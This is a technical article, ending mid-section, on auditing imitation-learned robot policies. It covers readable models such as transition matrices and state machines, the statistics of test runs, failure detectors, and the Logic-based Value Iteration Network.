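# Auditing imitation-learned policies with transition matrices, state machines and other readable models

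## Imitation learning, policies and transition matrices

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone or something doing it. These recordings are called demonstrations, such as a driver's steering recorded alongside camera images, or the path of a robot arm under remote control. A training algorithm uses the demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that gives an agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, based on what the agent has observed. The agent is whatever does the acting, such as a car, a robot arm or a marker on a simulated grid.

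Auditing a policy means finding out what it does, how it fails and whether anyone can repair it. This is difficult with imitation learning because the policy is usually a neural network, which people can't read directly. One way around this is to use a readable model, such as a table, state machine, tree or short program, that sets out the behaviour in terms a person can follow. The readable model can be part of the policy itself or a description of an already trained network.

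Imitation learning is widely used. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls it a core component of training large robot models, often in combination with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a shared dataset covering 527 skills on 22 kinds of robot. Engineers also train networks to copy controllers that work well but compute too slowly, so the expert need not be a person.

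### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats demonstrations as a supervised learning problem. Each recorded situation $s$ is an input and the expert's action $a$ is the right answer. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

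where $D$ is the set of recorded pairs. If the situations are few, the policy can be a plain table of counts. Writing $N(s,a)$ for the number of times the expert took action $a$ in situation $s$, the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = N(s,a) / \sum_{a'} N(s,a')$. An expert who passed through a situation eight times, accelerating on six occasions and coasting on two, yields probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

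The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* builds a policy as a table of action probabilities for the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car has to get up a hill. The car can accelerate left, coast or accelerate right. The chapter divides position and speed into ten bins each and uses ten expert runs to fill in the 100 cells. Anyone can read the table, including its gaps. In cells that the expert never entered, the policy gives all three actions the same probability.

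A camera image has far too many possible values for such a table, so a neural network replaces it, taking the observation as input and giving a distribution over actions as output. Training still raises the probability of the expert's actions. Small errors can carry the agent into situations that no demonstration covers, where the errors grow. Each entry in the count table has a clear meaning, such as how often the expert coasted at a given position and speed, but no single weight in the network does. In *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from each time step to the next, as a comparison for their own method. They note that its 1,024 hidden units do not directly correspond to steps of the task. Some of those units may record that the agent has picked up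 the sandwich, but nobody can tell which ones.

A policy is a black box in the sense that an auditor who has all its parameters can compute the action for any one observation, but may still be unable to tell from them which observations lead to a given action.

### From a rule to a transition matrix

Most work on readable policies starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026)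 uses a small grid as an example. The agent moves up, down, left or right, every move succeeds, and each state carries a reward of −1 except a few absorbing states, which the agent never leaves.

A grid position is a poor description of progress through a task with several steps. In *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) built an 8 × 8 toy kitchen in which the agent must fetch milk, then cereal, without bumping into furniture. A planner that saw only the grid fetched both in the right order in 38.92% of 5,000 rollouts (runs from a starting situation to an end). In 34.10%, it went to the cereal and never to the milk. The agent's grid position next to the cereal is the same whether or not it already has the milk.

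A state machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them when given inputs occur. The inputs here are propositions, statements about the world that are true or false at a given moment. Call them a ("the agent is at the milk"), b ("the agent is at the cereal") and o ("the agent is at an obstacle"), with e for an empty cell where none of these holds. The rule "go to a, then to b, and avoid obstacles o" then needs four states:

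- S0, in which the agent has yet to reach a;
- S1, in which it has reached a and has yet to reach b;
- G, the goal state, in which the task has ended in success;
- T, the trap state, in which it has ended in failure.

Once the machine enters G or T, it stays there. The transition matrix represents this machine numerically. Each entry $TM(f' \mid f, p)$ is the probability that the next machine state is $f'$ when the current one is $f$ and proposition $p$ is true. Each current state has its own table, with propositions as columns and next states as rows, and every column adds up to 1.

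Current state S0:

| Next state | a | b | o | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Current state S1:

| Next state | a | b | o | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Current state G:

| Next state | a | b | o | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
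| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Current state T:

| Next state | a | b | o | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To follow a run, look up one column at a time. An agent that meets e, b, e, a, e, b goes through S0, S0, S0, S1, S1 and G. The early visit to b was wasted effort but broke no rule, which a reader can see from the 1 in row S0 of the b column. (Layouts differ. In one diagram of the 2019 paper the propositions are the rows.)

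"Transitions" now refers to two things. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ describes the physical world, such as where the agent ends up if it steps north. $TM(f' \mid f, p)$ describes the task, and it alone does not determine which way the agent should step. A planner chooses the direction by working over pairs of grid cell and machine state (64 × 4 = 256 pairs in the kitchen), with a reward for reaching G and a penalty for ending in T. The Logic-based Value Iteration Network of the 2019 paper learns tables like $TM$ from demonstrations and plans with them.

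### One rule in four forms

Written as a matrix, the traffic rule "stop at a red light until it turns green" needs two working states, Drive and Wait, and the propositions r (the car is at a red light), h (the light is green) and e (empty road). The core of the rule is the column for r in state Drive. The other columns below define how the waiting ends.

| Next state | Drive, r | Wait, r | Wait, h | Wait, e |
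|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column covers a car that has moved off to empty road without a green light. Drawn as a state machine, the same content is a list of arrows:

```
Drive --red---------> Wait
Wait  --red---------> Wait
Wait  --green-------> Drive
Wait  --empty road--> Trap
```

A decision tree, which sorts a situation by a series of questions until it arrives at an action, can be as short as this:

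```
Is the light red?
    yes: stop
    no:  drive on
```

And a three-line program:

```
if light == red:   waiting = True
if light == green: waiting = False
action = stop if waiting else drive
```

These rules differ slightly. The tree and the program specify an action directly, while the matrix and the state machine only specify which events count as progress or failure, and the car stops because the planner avoids the trap. If a lorry hides the light while the car is waiting, the answer to "is the light red?" becomes no and the tree wrongly outputs "drive on", but the program correctly keeps `waiting` at True until green appears.

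### Where each form struggles

The lorry example illustrates a decision tree's weakness, which is that it maps the current observation to an action and remembers nothing. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) addresses this by using separate trees, some for choosing the action and some for updating a small memory. A program without persistent variables has the same weakness. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* gives the example of a repetitive task, where a stateless program cannot count the repetitions so far and use that count to choose what to do next. The paper's solution is a state machine whose states, called modes, each contain a small controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy of this type in which short programs both choose the actions and determine when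 to switch modes.

Matrices and state machines need a finite list of inputs, so they handle continuous inputs poorly. Someone has to cut speed or distance into bins, or define a proposition such as "the car is near the junction", and the model loses any variation within a bin. The 2019 network works on finite grids, and its designers left continuous states to future work. Trees do better because they can test whether a speed exceeds some threshold, but their outputs still come in steps. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted trees to a traffic controller that included proportional feedback, a response that grows smoothly with the error. A program can express this feedback in one line of arithmetic, but no finite tree can reproduce it exactly, and the trees' accuracy levelled off at about 97.5%.

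The ranking reverses when behaviour is probabilistic, because the matrix holds probabilities by design. Araki and colleagues built an unsafe driving example in 2019 by changing the red-light column so that the car enters the waiting state with probability 0.9 and carries on as before with probability 0.1. The arrows in a state machine can be labelled with the same probabilities. An ordinary tree or program gives one action per situation, so it would need a random draw added at the right place. But the 0.1 in the matrix applies to every red light. If the policy runs red lights mainly in the rain, the matrix will not show it unless rain is one of the propositions.

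Size can also make these models hard to read. The a-b-o rule takes 64 entries. A maze from the same 2019 paper, with four keys, four doors, a goal and obstacles, translates into a machine with 33 states, so with the empty proposition the full set of tables has 33 × 33 × 11 = 11,979 entries. Most would be zero, but that is still too many to take in at a glance. Trees grow as well. Bewley and colleagues wrote a fairly simple rule set for vehicles at junctions as a tree, and it had 39 leaves. Programs stay shortest, but a reader has to run them in their head, and a loop with three or four interacting variables can be harder to follow than a much longer table.

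### Requirements, and what an auditor asks

A readable model describes what a policy does. What somebody wants it to do is a separate matter, and needs a language of its own. A requirement on behaviour over time, written in a formal language, is a specification, and linear temporal logic is the usual choice of language. To the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒) it adds operators about time. Three of them cover every task that Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and planning with logical automata*, set their agents:

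- "eventually", ♦φ: there is a moment at which φ is true;
- "always", □φ: φ is true at every moment;
- "until", φ U ψ: φ stays true up to a moment at which ψ becomes true, and that moment does come.

The kitchen rule, ♦(a ∧ ♦b) ∧ □¬o, requires the agent to be at a at some moment, to be at b at that moment or later, and never to be at an obstacle. The traffic rule, □(r ⇒ (r U h)), requires that whenever the car is at a red light, it stays there until the light is green. Because "until" also requires the light to turn green eventually, a car that waits forever at a broken light violates the formula. Its state machine stays in Wait and never enters the trap state, so counting visits to the trap state would miss this violation.

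Software can translate such formulas into state machines, and Araki and colleagues used two packages for theirs. A requirement and a learned policy can therefore both be written as state machines and compared.

An auditor wants to know what a learned policy does, how often it fails, whether it meets a stated requirement and whether it can be corrected. In the unsafe driving example, the red-light column helps answer all four questions. It shows that the policy ignores red lights with probability 0.1 per light, so the policy does not always satisfy the traffic rule. It also contains the two numbers that a person would have to change to correct the policy. A black-box policy has no such column, so the auditor has to start from test runs.

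## What test runs reveal about a black-box policy

An auditor can use test runs on any policy, including one with a readable model inside it, because the method only requires starting the policy and watching it. The auditor chooses starting situations, runs the policy from each one, sorts the runs by outcome, and calculates how far the observed rate of each outcome could be from the true rate.

### Choosing situations and classifying outcomes

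A policy's success rate depends on the situations it starts from. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested a robot that cleans up spills. Its policy succeeded in 80% of 50 runs with a white towel and a short blue mug, similar to what it had seen in training, but in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to control such differences. They compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained on a single task, running each combination of task, policy and test condition 50 times on real robots and 200 times in simulation. Before each real run, an operator rearranged the scene until it matched a reference image laid over the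 live camera picture. The policies ran in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was next. Without these steps, a change in lighting could be mistaken for a difference between policies.

The choice of test conditions affected the result. Under ordinary conditions, the pretrained policies with extra training on the task were measurably better than the single-task ones on three of 16 simulated tasks. With different lighting, textures and camera positions, they were measurably better on ten.

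Testers also have to decide what counts as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that 98 stated a success criterion, and no two criteria were the same. One grasping paper required the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation.

Even with a clear criterion, people make scoring mistakes. The TRI team had a second group recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of cases and on 6.25% of the more detailed yes/no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Errors of this size hardly matter for a policy that fails half the time, but they could hide a true failure rate of 1%.

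### How many runs are enough

In 2019 Araki and colleagues used their Logic-based Value Iteration Network (LVIN) to direct a robot arm that packed a lunchbox. The arm succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, and in the other two the banana slipped out of its hand. The observed success rate is 90%, but 20 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

The Clopper–Pearson interval measures that room. It contains every true success rate $p$ under which a result as extreme as the observed one would not be too surprising. For $X$ successes in 20 runs, its limits solve

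$$P(X \ge 18 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 18 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 99%. The policy could be failing one time in three or one time in a hundred.

Small tests are common because every real run occupies a robot and a person. The appendix of *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, for every possible result of ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten give an interval of 72% to 100% for the true success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin for ten runs at about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs per task to reduce the margin to about 10 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

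For safety the usual question is how rare a failure is, and often the test has produced none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
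| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

At five minutes a run, 299 runs take about 25 hours. The demonstration fails if any run fails. To allow for one failure, the auditor would have to plan for 473 runs before testing starts.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent draws from the situations the auditor cares about. Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials may not be independent, because they can share a set-up, an operator or one long session of continuous operation. A test may also cover only a few situations. In a towel-folding experiment, Snyder and colleagues repeated five starting scenes ten times each. Fifty runs of that kind measure performance on the five scenes quite well but provide much less information about a sixth. The interval also applies only to the network tested. The TRI team note that their intervals leave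 out the variation that would come from retraining the same network.

Comparing two policies, or one policy before and after a repair, takes even more runs because both success rates are uncertain. Testing 20 times, then adding another 20 if the difference isn't yet convincing, inflates the false-positive rate of an ordinary significance test, since each look is another chance for a difference to appear by luck. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that allows repeated looks. The auditor fixes a maximum number of trials and an overall false-positive rate, for example 500 and 5%. The method spreads that 5% evenly over the 500 possible stopping points and calculates in advance which pairs of success counts differ enough to stop at each one. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

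Large gaps show up quickly this way, but small ones take many more trials. The difference between the two towels and mugs took 7 to 14 trials per condition to confirm, depending on the method and the maximum. Two robot policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs each, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that a gap of this size would need about 500 trials per policy.

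Few published robot experiments are that large. Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey give the number of trials used to calculate a reported rate. Gao and colleagues cite an audit that found many claimed improvements on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, were not statistically significant. The TRI team see a significant risk that many robotics papers "are measuring statistical noise".

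Simulation makes it easier to do many runs, but the simulator has to match reality. Two of the TRI tasks went better on the real robot than in simulation, the reverse of what the team expected. For one of them, turning a mug the right way up, a likely reason was that the simulator stopped each run at a fixed time while human operators let the robot finish. When the team applied the same time limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to get a tight confidence interval from a small number of real runs. One standard tool it mentions, Hoeffding's inequality, also works for partial scores between 0 and 1, but with 50 real runs it gives a margin of 19 percentage points either way.

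### Why accurate imitation can still fail

A much easier test than running the policy is to check how often it picks the expert's action in recorded situations it did not train on. This test covers only situations the expert reached, though, and the policy will reach others when it runs. The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* gives the example of a racing driver who never drifts onto the grass. A policy trained on that driver has no information about how to get off the grass, and a test on the driver's recordings will not reveal this.

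Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the resulting damage in their 2010 paper *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

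Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations the expert would also have reached, so the probability that it makes a mistake at all during the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the extra cost. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 extra units of cost. If the policy recovered after each mistake, so that each one added a cost of 1 at a single step, the bound would be 0.1.

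This is a worst case, and how close a policy comes to it depends on how well the task tolerates mistakes. Experiments by Araki and colleagues in 2019 show the range. Their convolutional baseline is a network that plans without a transition matrix. The plain value iteration network is the grid-only planner from the kitchen example. "Action accuracy" is the share of the expert's actions that a policy predicted correctly.

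| Task | Policy | Action accuracy | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Convolutional baseline | 98.29% | 99.20% |
| Kitchen | LVIN | 98.85% | 99.84% |
| Maze with keys and doors | Convolutional baseline | 98.82% | 82.80% |
| Maze with keys and doors | LVIN | 99.49% | 100.00% |
| Lunchbox packing (simulated) | Convolutional baseline | 99.06% | 71.90% |
| Lunchbox packing (simulated) | LVIN | 99.67% | 83.20% |
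| Lunchbox packing (simulated) | LVIN given the correct matrix | 99.46% | 83.20% |
| Driving | Plain value iteration network | 99.39% | 99.90% |
| Driving | LVIN | 99.35% | 99.60% |

In lunchbox packing, the convolutional baseline got 99.06% of the actions right but failed in more than a quarter of the runs. LVIN got 99.67% right and still failed in about a sixth, so a readable matrix doesn't eliminate such failures. Supplying the correct matrix didn't help, which suggests that the failures came from the part of the network that handles movement.

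If every wrong action made the run fail and errors were equally likely at each step, an accuracy of 99.06% would lead to 71.90% success after about 35 steps. The same calculation gives about 56 steps for LVIN. Runs of the same task are unlikely to differ that much in length, so some wrong actions must do more harm than others. In the kitchen, many wrong actions seem to do no harm, since success rates there are higher than action accuracy. The expert was a shortest-path algorithm, and an open room often has several equally short paths, so a policy can choose a different action from the expert without taking a longer path.

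Tests on physical robots also show that a modest drop in prediction error can accompany a large rise in success rate. Snyder and colleagues compared an earlier and a later version of a towel-folding policy from a single training run. The average squared error in predicting the expert's actions fell from 0.00161 to 0.00135 between the two versions, while the success rate rose from 56% to 92%.

One remedy, data set aggregation, is to run the policy, ask the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, and train again with those answers added. If an expert is available, an auditor can use the first two steps to measure the policy's accuracy in the situations it reaches.

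### What a table of outcomes shows

Sorting failures by type gives an auditor more information than a success rate does. Araki and colleagues sorted the failures across all 5,000 runs of each policy in a kitchen task, where the correct order is milk, then cereal.

| Outcome | Plain value iteration network | Convolutional baseline | LVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in the correct order | 38.92% | 99.20% | 99.84% |
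| Cereal only | 34.10% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Milk only | 19.88% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Both, in the wrong order | 5.28% | 0.74% | 0.02% |
| Neither | 1.82% | 0.06% | 0.10% |

With 5,000 runs, these rates are precise. The plain network reached neither item in 1.82% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.2%. The table also shows that 37 of the convolutional baseline's 40 failures were visits in the wrong order, a weakness that a single success rate would not reveal. A test of 50 runs would have had a 69% chance of including no wrong-order visits.

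Araki and colleagues attribute the plain network's failures to its lack of memory, which is convincing because they know how the network works. The percentages alone would also fit a policy that goes to whichever item is closer, or one that learned to value the cereal too highly. The milk-only runs are even less clear because the categories record only which items the agent visited. An agent that stayed beside the milk and one that hit a chair on the way to the cereal could end up in the same row.

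An auditor can narrow this down with more runs, without looking inside the network. Sorting the runs by which item was closer to the start would test the distance explanation. To test memory, the auditor could bring the agent to the same square twice, once before it visits the milk and once after, and compare the next actions. If they never differ, the policy isn't using its history at that square. However, the auditor has to suspect a particular failure before designing a test for it, so no test will target a failure that nobody thought of.

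The TRI team saw a failure of this sort in a policy fine-tuned to turn a cup upside down, which succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 simulated runs. Recordings showed that in 89 runs the arm never left its starting pose. This did not happen when the team changed the lighting and textures, which should have made the task harder. The cause can't be determined from the runs alone. Motionless frames at the start of some demonstrations can make a policy slow to start moving, but the team had already removed those frames from the fine-tuning data, and the pretrained policy did substantially better at the same task before fine-tuning.

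After the evaluation, the same team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. In a smaller follow-up in simulation, the corrected policy did about as well as the original under ordinary conditions and better when conditions changed. Auditors can't tell from a success rate alone that a bug has lowered it by a few points.

### Policies too large for a small readable model

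The best argument for testing a policy as a black box is that many current policies can't be audited with anything like a transition matrix. The TRI policy takes in six camera images, the positions of two robot arms and a written instruction, and produces 20 numbers for each of the next 16 time steps. Nobody has a short list of propositions that captures what it responds to, and test runs don't need one. Test runs also cover the whole system, including the cameras and the grippers, so they can reveal failures that the matrix for the lunchbox task leaves out, such as a banana slipping out of the hand.

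Test runs can also be used to train a failure detector, which monitors the policy as it works and raises an alarm when a run appears to be going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The detector is trained on runs from a range of tasks, each labeled a success or failure, and uses the network's internal activity to compute a failure score at each step. The aim is a single detector that also works on tasks that were not in its training data.

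Designers set the alarm threshold with a technique called conformal prediction. In the simplest version, they take 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If a new successful run is like those 99, it has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) both let the threshold vary during a run. *FailureSpot* tries to pinpoint when a failure begins and tests its detector on three policies.

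This guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches any particular share of failures. When failures are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make false alarms outnumber correct ones. If a policy fails in 2% of runs and the detector catches 90% of those failures, it will raise 18 correct alarms and about 49 false ones in 1,000 runs.

A detector also needs to raise its alarm early, because an alarm after the robot has dropped the glass is of little use. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) therefore judges a detector both by its false alarms and by how early in a failed run its score first crosses the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes alarms earlier but false alarms more common. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors, raising an alarm if either one does, and tests the combination on six real tasks with roughly 80 runs.

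The 5% no longer holds if the robot works in conditions unlike those of the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by changing the data used to train and calibrate the detector, without changing the policy. All of these detectors give an auditor a score and a time but no reason for the failure in terms of the task, so the auditor has to look at the recording to find out what happened.

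To help explain a policy's behavior, researchers have begun to study the network's internal activity. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from that activity, such as which object the instruction refers to. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes on vision-language-action models and identified the link between instruction and scene with over 99% accuracy. The paper concludes that the fault it investigated arises later, in the part that produces the movements, which a table of outcomes couldn't show. This diagnosis assumes that the network uses the information the probes found, but a probe can also find information that the network never uses. A stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the robot's movements change.

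A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a policy's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers look at the situations that activate a feature and try to name it. The method was first used on language models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explains that a language model's intermediate activity can be translated into words from its vocabulary, which researchers can check for sense. Robot movements have no such vocabulary, so the names are harder to check.

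Features also don't carry over from one model to the next. A sparse autoencoder learns features specific to the network it was trained on, which makes models hard to compare. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* acknowledges this limitation in its own work. Some researchers are trying to train a shared set of features across several models. Until that works, an auditor who has spent weeks naming one policy's features may have to start again when the developer trains a new one.

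## Learning a policy with a readable state machine inside it

If an auditor has a say in training, the developer can build a state machine into the policy that the auditor can read and the policy uses to choose its actions. The auditor then doesn't have to try to name the features of a finished network. This requires extra information, and the methods below differ mostly in what that information is.

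### Planning with a grid model and a state machine

The Logic-based Value Iteration Network (LVIN), which Araki and colleagues published in 2019, models movement and task rules separately. A grid model $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which has the same role as the earlier $T(s' \mid s, a)$, describes movement, and the transition matrix $TM(f' \mid f, p)$ describes the task rules. A proposition map $M$ links the two by assigning each cell $s$ the proposition $M(s)$ that is true there, so stepping onto the milk's cell in the kitchen also moves the state machine from S0 to S1.

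A single transition table covering the kitchen's 256 pairs of cell and machine state, with eight possible moves, would need 524,288 entries. After the split, a person needs to read only the 64 entries that contain the task rules.

LVIN chooses actions by value iteration, a standard planning method that calculates how good each situation is by working backwards from the goal, one step per round. Each round makes three updates:

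$$Q(s,f,a) \leftarrow R(s,f,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s',f)$$

$$\hat V(s,f) \leftarrow \max_a Q(s,f,a)$$

$$V(s,f) \leftarrow \sum_{f'} TM(f' \mid f, M(s))\, \hat V(s,f')$$

The top line calculates an action value $Q$, which is the reward $R$ plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the value of the cell the agent would reach. The middle line keeps the value of the best action. The bottom line, which ordinary value iteration doesn't have, passes values between machine states. If the agent arrives at a cell in state $f$ and the proposition there moves the machine to $f'$, arriving in $f$ is worth as much as being there in $f'$.

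A corridor of three cells shows the effect. The milk is at the left end, the cereal is at the right end, and the rule is milk first, then cereal. Set $\gamma$ to 0.9, fix the value of the goal state at 1 and give no other reward. Arriving at the cereal in S1 ends the task, so it is worth 1. Being in the middle cell in S1 is then worth 0.9, and being at the milk in S1 is worth 0.81. Since the milk moves the machine from S0 to S1, arriving there in S0 is also worth 0.81. These are the resulting action values in the middle cell:

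| Machine state | Move left, to the milk | Move right, to the cereal |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| S1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The agent goes left in S0 and right in S1, although it stands in the same cell. The grid-only planner can't do both.

LVIN runs these updates as layers of a neural network, following the value iteration network that Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016. Summing over neighbouring cells is a convolution, as used in image networks, and taking the maximum is another standard layer. Training can therefore adjust the reward, the grid model and the matrix together by comparing the planner's output with the expert's actions. This takes a lot of computation, because values spread only one cell per round, so there must be enough rounds to cover the longest route, and every machine state needs its own map of values. Araki and colleagues describe the scaling as poor.

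### What the 2019 version needs from its users

LVIN's training data record four things at every time step: the agent's cell $s_t$, the machine state $f_t$, the proposition at that cell and the expert's action $a_t$. Training minimises two losses:

$$\text{state loss} = -\log TM(f_{t+1} \mid f_t, M(s_t))$$

$$\text{action loss} = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, f_t)$$

Here $\pi$ converts the action values $Q(s_t, f_t, \cdot)$ into probabilities, giving larger values larger probabilities. The action loss is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that its corrections pass back through every round of planning. On its own, the state loss is lowest when each column of the matrix matches the frequencies in the data, much as the count table for the mountain car does.

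The machine-state labels take the most work to obtain. They come from software that reports the current machine state during training, which Araki and colleagues call a logic oracle. In 2019 they argued that such software is often easy to write, since GPS can show when a car has reached home or school. A year later they were less optimistic, and wrote that labelling every time step is almost equivalent to knowing the automaton in advance.

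The later view is more convincing. Whoever labels the kitchen demonstrations must already know that reaching the milk changes what the agent should do next and that reaching the cereal first does not. A person who knows that could write the matrix by hand, and the 2019 results suggest that this would barely lower the success rate. The network succeeded in 99.76% of kitchen runs and 98.40% of driving runs with a handwritten matrix, compared with 99.84% and 99.60% with a learned one.

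The labels also limit what an auditor can learn from the matrix. If the oracle applies the official traffic rule, the state loss pulls the matrix towards that rule, whether or not the drivers in the recordings obeyed it. An auditor who wants to find the rule the demonstrators followed needs a method that works without such labels.

The convolutional baseline also learned a transition matrix, and in the kitchen it predicted the next machine state correctly 99.73% of the time, as often as LVIN did. But it learned this matrix separately and, unlike LVIN, never used it to choose an action, so changing the matrix doesn't change the behaviour. Anyone who commissions a readable policy should check that its actions depend on the part people will read.

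### Inferring the machine from unlabelled demonstrations

The 2020 version treats the machine state as something that training has to infer. It uses a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences in which an unseen state changes from step to step and influences what an observer can record. The unseen state is the machine state, and the record consists of the agent's positions and actions. The model describes how a demonstration could have come about:

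1. Draw a number of machine states, a transition matrix and a reward for each machine state from prior distributions, which express how likely each value is before any data arrive.
2. Run the three planning updates to obtain a policy.
3. At each time step, draw an action from the policy, move the agent, look up the proposition at its new cell and draw the next machine state from the matrix.

Training searches for matrices and rewards that make the demonstrated actions probable, taking into account every sequence of machine states that could have produced them. An exact answer would take too much computation, so the researchers use stochastic variational inference, which adjusts a simpler distribution until it is as close as possible to the exact one.

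Because the model includes planning, the expert's route counts as evidence, as do the objects the expert visits. Araki and colleagues (2021) give obstacles as the example. A competent expert never touches one, so "obstacle" never appears in the list of propositions that came true. But the expert takes longer routes around obstacles, which would be improbable if obstacles were harmless.

### How the priors shape the matrix

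Each column of the matrix has a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Araki and colleagues start with all the prior's parameters at 0.5, which favours columns with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0. With two possible next states, a column drawn from this prior has a 41% chance of containing an entry above 0.9, compared with 20% under a uniform prior.

This prior suits tasks with firm rules, but it can understate rare exceptions. Suppose a driver stops at 99 red lights and runs one, and the machine states are known. Under this prior alone, the most probable matrix puts the probability of running a light at about 0.5%, half the observed rate. The effect shrinks as violations accumulate, but auditors are often looking for rare violations.

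Other priors encode assumptions about the task:

- the goal and trap states lead back to themselves;
- obstacles lead to the trap state;
- an empty cell leaves the machine state unchanged;
- the goal state has a positive reward and the trap state a negative one.

For the rule "milk, then cereal, and avoid obstacles", the matrix has 16 columns, four for each of its four states. These assumptions favour a particular answer in 12 of them, so only the milk and cereal columns in S0 and S1 are determined by the demonstrations alone. The data can outweigh a prior, but when the finished matrix sends obstacles to the trap state, that entry partly reflects the designers' assumptions.

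### Starting the search with a Hankel matrix

Variational inference can settle on a poor matrix when every small change to it makes the fit worse, even if a very different matrix would fit better. Araki and colleagues reduce this risk by first deriving a rough state machine from the demonstrations and using it as an additional prior.

They begin by reducing each demonstration to a string of propositions. An agent that crosses an empty cell, reaches a, crosses another empty cell and reaches b produces "eaeb". The strings then fill a Hankel matrix, in which each row is an opening, each column is an ending, and each entry is the share of demonstrations that consist of that opening followed by that ending. Part of their example, based on 100 demonstrations, looks like this:

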